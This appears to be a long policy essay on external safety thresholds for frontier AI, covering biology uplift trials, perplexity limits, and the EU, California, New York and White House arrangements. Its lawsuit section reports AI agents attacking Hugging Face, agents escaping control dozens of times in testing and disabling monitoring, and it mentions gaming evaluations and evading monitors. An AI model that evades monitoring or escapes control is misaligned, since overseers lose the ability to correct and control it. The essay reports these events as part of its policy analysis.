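The draft rule uses the upper bound because the worry is that the model helps too much. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as did the FDA's margin for comparing a new vaccine with an old one. A small trial has a wide interval, so it will usually fail the rule.

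In an invented trial with 32 people in each group, 8 succeed without the model and 12 succeed with it, so the ratio of success rates is 1.5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/12 − 1/32 + 1/8 − 1/32), or 0.38. The vaccine calculation could leave out the group-size terms (1/32 here) because so few volunteers fell ill. The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from about 0.7 to 3.2.

That result is consistent with both no effect and a tripling. The developer could truthfully announce that it had found no statistically significant uplift, and a critic could truthfully say that the model might triple an amateur's chances. The model fails under the draft rule because 3.2 is above 2.

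If the model makes no difference and a quarter of people succeed either way, the trial would need roughly 100 people per group to give the developer an 80% chance of passing (80% power). An 80% chance requires the distance from no effect to a doubling, ln 2 = 0.693, to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(6/n), so n = 6 × (2.80 ÷ 0.693)², or about 98.

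If the model truly raises success by a quarter, the number rises to about 185. A model that clearly helps can still pass. If 110 of 320 people succeed with it and 80 of 320 succeed without it (again invented figures), the ratio is 1.4 and the interval runs from 1.1 to 1.8. The draft rule allows some help, so somebody has to decide how much to allow.

A bigger trial reduces noise but doesn't correct for people using the model badly. If a model doubles the success rate of those who use it well, and only half the group does, the trial will show a ratio of 1.5. A large trial can therefore produce seemingly strong evidence that a dangerous model is safe. Drug researchers facing this problem sometimes add a third group that gets a treatment known to work. An AI trial might add a group with a human tutor. If even the tutor doesn't raise the success rate, the trial couldn't have detected much help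 from a model either.

### What real trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial so far. In summer 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

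The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial could easily have missed a benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, they calculated, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. These models would have failed the draft rule, because 2.62 is above 2. If only 6.6% of people succeed unaided, ruling out a doubling takes about 460 people per group. At up to 156 laboratory hours per person, the two groups together could need over 140,000 hours.

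Other results from the same trial lean toward some benefit. A larger share of the model group than of the other group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis pooling all five tasks estimated the uplift at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

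Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance and defined success for each task, but they set no level of uplift that would count as dangerous. They write that nobody agrees on what level would be meaningful. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for one task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They did this before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used a model, so they could not have known which group the change would help. Without that safeguard, such a late change could favor a sponsor.

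This is probably the trial Anthropic meant when it said it had supported an extensive laboratory study and was still in a "zone of ambiguity" about biology. Anthropic didn't name the study, but Hong and colleagues published six days before that statement and thank four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations. Two newer models came out while the participants were still working, and by publication Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.6.

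The answer looks different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

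The two intervals do not quite overlap, since one ends at 2.62 and the other starts at 2.63. They measure different outcomes, and the choice between them would have mattered to a regulator. One who had chosen computer tasks would have failed these models, and one who had chosen laboratory work would have had too little data to decide.

Developers' own trials have been much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic says it compared people using Claude with people using the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. A trial with 10 people per group that counted only passes and failures would miss a true doubling of the pass rate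 from 25% to 50% at least four times in five. Anthropic's trial was probably more sensitive because detailed grades carry more information, but a group of ten is still very small.

Hands-on trials are also slow to set up. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

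Experts also cannot predict how a trial will come out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the eight-week trial. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. Both figures were far too high, and the trial did not show the predicted gap.

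### A number for the model itself

Setting the limit on the model would be much quicker than setting it on what people can do with the model. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely next tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both.

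Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits," based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. OpenAI also published its own scores. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that the company measured them on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Davidmanheim quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the scores are natural logarithms, perplexity would fall from about 2.7 to about 2.

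This bar is precise and needs no volunteers, and a developer can check it before anyone uses the model.

Anthropic replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

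First, loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a composite measure of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

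Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

The evidence mostly supports Kaplan on the first point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have let through nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. At the same perplexity, their capability still rose 52% as fast as at the leading edge (interval 35% to 75%). If the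 same holds for the big companies' models, which is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Gaming is another instance of the rule-out problem. A vaccine sponsor can't easily make a useless vaccine look effective in a blinded trial, but an AI company can easily make a capable model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data.

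Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1.4 on a word, the one that treats it as a single token has a loss of 1.4 per token, and the one that splits it in two averages 0.7. Measuring loss per character would remove most of that difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts.

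A more basic problem is that nobody knows what a given score means for safety. Perplexity is a surrogate measure, like the reduction in amyloid that led the FDA to approve aducanumab. Pachocki admits not knowing which capabilities will appear at a score of 0.68 to 0.70, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

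Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the danger but much harder to measure. In November, Anthropic and METR could estimate the last of these only roughly. Larsen and colleagues would accept the perplexity limit despite its flaws, because it is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety argument. But they want a reasonable third party to rule on it, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who would.

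### Is it too early for an outside number?

One view is that AI measurement is too immature for outsiders to set numerical limits. Anthropic wrote in February that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers." Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that the standard biology tests soon become too easy for models. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that such tests don't capture how models "perform for the test," and that overseers should govern through inquiry instead. The uplift trials strongly support this view. If a regulator had set the limit at a doubling in 2025, one study's result would have been well above it and another's would have been inconclusive.

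The opposing view is that the FDA didn't wait for certainty either. Its vaccine chief admitted that there was no calculation behind the 50%, and the agency published the figure before any large trial had produced results, when no regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine. Any threshold includes a decision about how much risk to accept, and people would still have to make that decision even with better measurement.

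The FDA was unsure only about where to draw the line. It knew how to count infections, and researchers had been running placebo-controlled vaccine trials for decades. In AI, people are unsure about both the line and the measurement. A badly chosen bar could also do harm. If a regulator picked the wrong task, a dangerous model could pass and people would become less cautious. If it demanded 200 people and eight weeks of laboratory work before every release, it would delay models that also help scientists and doctors, perhaps without making anyone safer.

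So it probably is too early for an outsider to set a permanent limit on uplift or capability. But this supports self-set bars much less than it may seem to. If the tests are too weak for a regulator to draw a conclusion, they are too weak for a chief executive as well, and somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. Honest judges will usually agree when the evidence is clear, whoever employs them, but their own interests can affect the answer more when it is unclear.

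### Jobs that don't need a number

A bar involves four jobs: writing it, measuring against it, judging the result and enforcing the judgment. An outsider could do most of the writing without naming a figure. The outsider could specify the task, the control group, how much training people get in using the model, and when a reassuring result expires. Most usefully, the outsider could specify that doubt counts against the developer, so that a trial too small to exclude serious uplift doesn't count as evidence of safety. The FDA's vaccine guidance included many details of this kind alongside the 50% figure, such as a suggested case definition and how long to follow volunteers.

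Outsiders can already take the measurements. The nonprofit Active Site ran the eight-week trial, and its funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had no authority over the design. But an outside tester needs the developer to supply the model with its safeguards switched off, ideally early enough for the result to affect the decision to release it.

Judging evidence doesn't require a numerical threshold either. The FDA had none when it turned down thalidomide or, decades later, the request to bring back hydroxychloroquine. An outside judge of AI models could likewise read a developer's whole argument, including the unredacted data, and find it too weak. Two such judges might disagree about a close case, but neither would be ruling on their own company's product. Enforcing a ruling would require the legal power to stop a release.

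## Who judges AI developers' evidence from outside, and with what power?

Since August 2026, the European Union has had the legal power to take a risky AI model off the market. The AI laws in California and New York do not include that power. The White House also lacks it, but has delayed a release anyway. Other outsiders test models, review developers' arguments or sue over what went wrong, but most do only one or two of the four jobs.

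### Keeping your own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for its most advanced models. The developer chooses the thresholds for deciding whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and must describe them in the framework. The framework must also describe the developer's safeguards and use of outside testers, but the law doesn't set a standard for how good the safeguards must be.

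California requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state therefore enforces honesty and consistency, but the company sets the bar, tests its models and judges the results.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, works much like California's law, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set a safety bar by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

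Laws like these can give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises 500 hours of testing and does 400 has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and does 100 probably hasn't. Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Breaking the main policy would not necessarily break the law, although misleading the public about it might be illegal.

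Much of SB 53's effect depends on how California applies it. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said its own framework was ambiguous, and a court enforcing the law would have to decide what such wording meant. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's implementation of the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Europe can overrule the company

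The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. This bar is external but about as vague as the "may be effective" test for emergency drugs.

A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets out the steps in more detail. A company that signs defines its own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk, and it goes ahead only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators, whom it chooses. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but it does not need the office's approval to release a model.

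So far this resembles California's approach, but the Commission can act if it finds the reasoning weak. It can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require stronger safeguards or order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission is therefore an external arbiter, even though it has published no numerical threshold that a model must meet. Its main weakness is timing, because an AI developer can sell its model in Europe until the Commission objects, whereas a vaccine sponsor had to wait for the FDA's answer. Even under the weaker American drug law in force before 1962, the FDA had 60 days to review a drug before it could be sold.

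### Numbers that don't measure safety

These laws do contain exact numbers, but they are mainly measures of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26, and their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

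Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the European threshold but below the American one. The developer can use this figure to determine which rules apply, but not whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

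Lawmakers had good reasons to base the threshold on compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, the figure is hard to dispute, and a high threshold spares small companies. But the threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations with about 6.7 × 10^25 a year later, which is below California's line.

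The EU partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

### An accord without a penalty

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

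*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

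The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves. An auditor can check whether a company follows a weak standard without having the authority to strengthen it.

The auditor also depends on the company for its fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from how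 the auditors were paid. The White House accord includes none of the protections tested in Gujarat.

The accord also includes no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The nine vaccine developers who made a joint pledge in 2020 also restrained themselves partly because of competition. But their pledge relied on the FDA to decide what evidence was good enough, and no agency does that under the accord.

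### A real delay and a secret bar

The Trump administration has gone further in practice than the accord suggests. On June 2, 2026, the president signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency runs classified tests under the order that help determine which models its framework covers. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

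Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied, though it said it would have preferred a different kind of launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the government had cleared the model for wide release.

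For those two weeks, the arrangement looked a lot like drug regulation. An outside body tested the product, the government judged the result, and the company waited. The process was also quick, which weakens the argument that government review must be too slow for AI.

But the public doesn't know what GPT-5.6 had to pass. The administration finished its testing framework in August and had not released it by the time CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that it is unclear even which models it covers.

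The government could publish the standard for passing its tests and still keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass. In 2020 the White House found it hard to shorten the FDA's two-month follow-up period because the companies and newspapers already knew the figure. If officials now relaxed the cyber standard for a favored company, or tightened it for one they disliked, outsiders would have no published figure to check the change against. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure and court review.

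### Who gets to look inside

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, and developers give it access voluntarily. That access can be extensive. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards were off when the institute tested the model's ability to attack networks. The institute designs its own tests and publishes many of its findings, but it cannot block a release. CAISI has also relied on voluntary agreements, which it had with Google, Microsoft and xAI before the June order, according to a security executive quoted in CPO Magazine.

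Anthropic chooses who reviews its risk reports, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Under Anthropic's policy, neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company. Close personal relationships with its employees also disqualify a reviewer. The reviewer sees the report with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them, and may publish criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

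The timing is less favorable to the reviewer, who usually receives the report after the executives have made their decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week of giving it to them. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment, by which time many of the models in the report are already on sale. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, but it doesn't promise this. It also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, which does not cover whether its decisions were right.

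METR's criticism in May 2026 of Anthropic's claims about automated research shows what a reviewer can achieve without the power to make Anthropic redo the analysis or withdraw a model. Anthropic's next report, in August, included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its progress, which gave METR something more definite to examine. METR then found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

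Three days before METR published its review, Anthropic had warned investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Securities law may have influenced Anthropic as much as METR's argument did. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be frank about its progress, whatever it thought of the review.

Since then Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require them at other companies too. They should be much harder to mislead than someone who reads a finished report. They could also raise concerns before a decision, though the company would still make it.

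### Judging after the damage

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's account that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is interference with rights the public shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state calling the attack "entirely foreseeable."

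OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A lawsuit has some advantages over a voluntary review. Nobody has to write a precise safety bar in advance, and a judge can order a company to change its practices. The state can demand documents, and it learned from OpenAI that the company had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. But subpoenas have limits. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages.

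The fines might be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it much more than the fines.

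The case could also affect how much companies disclose. The attorney general cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky, though hiding them is risky too, since the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public.

A court also has to wait for something to go wrong. That is tolerable for an intrusion that exposed five customer datasets, but a ruling would be much less useful after an attack that killed thousands of people, because the harm would be irreversible and the company might be unable to pay the damages.

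### Should a regulator have to approve a model first?

American drug regulation grew out of a disaster in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common drug after its own laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed the 1938 drug safety law in response.

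*Certified Safe* (2024) tells this story to argue for approval regulation of AI, under which a company cannot sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves the evidence. The proposal has four main stages:

1. **Before training.** A developer planning a model above a compute threshold applies for permission. It submits a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of its security measures.
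2. **During training.** The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. **After training.** The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. **After approval.** The regulator sets conditions for using the model and for keeping it safe.

Under this arrangement, an outside regulator would write the requirements, judge the evidence and enforce the requirements, while the developer would do most of the measuring, as with vaccines. The regulator would write requirements for each model, so it would not need one permanent number for all of them, but it would still set them before seeing the final results.

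The proposal takes its procedure mainly from aircraft certification. As evidence that certification works, *Certified Safe* cites the fact that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad. The US aviation regulator had certified that plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. An approval system is less protective if the regulator lets the company do the judging.

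Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the main case for caution in *An FDA for AI?* Daniel Carpenter is the political scientist whose research on FDA deadlines linked rushed approvals to later safety problems. They find several places where a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
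- **Nobody can estimate some of the harms.** A drug regulator usually knows roughly what can go wrong, and can count how often it does.
- **The risks can spread.** A drug mostly harms people who take it, while a model can harm people who have never used it.
- **Many companies are involved.** One may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

Defining the product seems to be the most serious problem. A regulator would be overwhelmed if it reviewed every change, but could miss a dangerous modification if it reviewed only new models. The spread of risks, however, is partly an argument for requiring approval earlier, since a recall can't undo a theft or an attack.

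Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval regulation altogether. They think experience with other AI rules and better tests could solve some of these problems. *Certified Safe* also lists reliable experiments as one of its five main challenges, and it urges governments and companies to improve their tests before approval begins. The two works differ more over how ready anyone is for approval regulation than over whether it should be the goal.

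Events since 2024 have strengthened each side's case on different points. The government's review of GPT-5.6 showed that officials can hold back a model and clear it within weeks. The laboratory trials of biological uplift showed that tests can be inconclusive even after months. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented it, though requiring approval before training or risky tests might have.

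### What Congress is considering

No federal law requires a developer to get approval. After the June executive order, supporters of mandatory review urged Congress to turn the voluntary arrangement into law, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In July, two House members proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

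The proposals have since become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act** would require a license before release, with independent organizations doing the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as public release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.
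- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would also use independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The original FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors and aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of that act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

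Anthropic accepts the principle behind such bills, since its own policy favors having third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering them. It suggests that independent bodies could enforce standards through voluntary arrangements in the meantime. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation also include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

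Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. A draft bill that it shared with Congress leaked in the fall. Calvin objected that the bill would override important parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record and pointed to its support for SB 53.

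The table shows who does each of the four jobs under the current arrangements, and who would do them under the two strictest bills.

| Rule or outside body | Writing the bar | Measuring | Judging | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | EU sets a broad duty; company writes the criteria | Company and evaluators it chooses; Commission can also test | Company first; Commission can overrule it | Commission, through fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
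| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Company | Company | Company; courts can decide whether it kept its promises | State, through fines |
| White House accord | Company | Company and an auditor it hires | Company, with its board committee | Nobody |
| US review before release | Federal agencies, in secret | NSA and CAISI | Federal government | No legal power, but OpenAI complied |
| UK AI Security Institute | Designs tests but sets no bar for release | The institute | Publishes findings | Nobody |
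| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic, with some work by METR | METR gives an opinion; Anthropic decides | Nobody |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Existing state law | State investigators, after the event | Court | Court |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Federal government | Independent organizations | Federal government | Federal government, by refusing a license |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federal government | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal government | Federal government, by blocking release |
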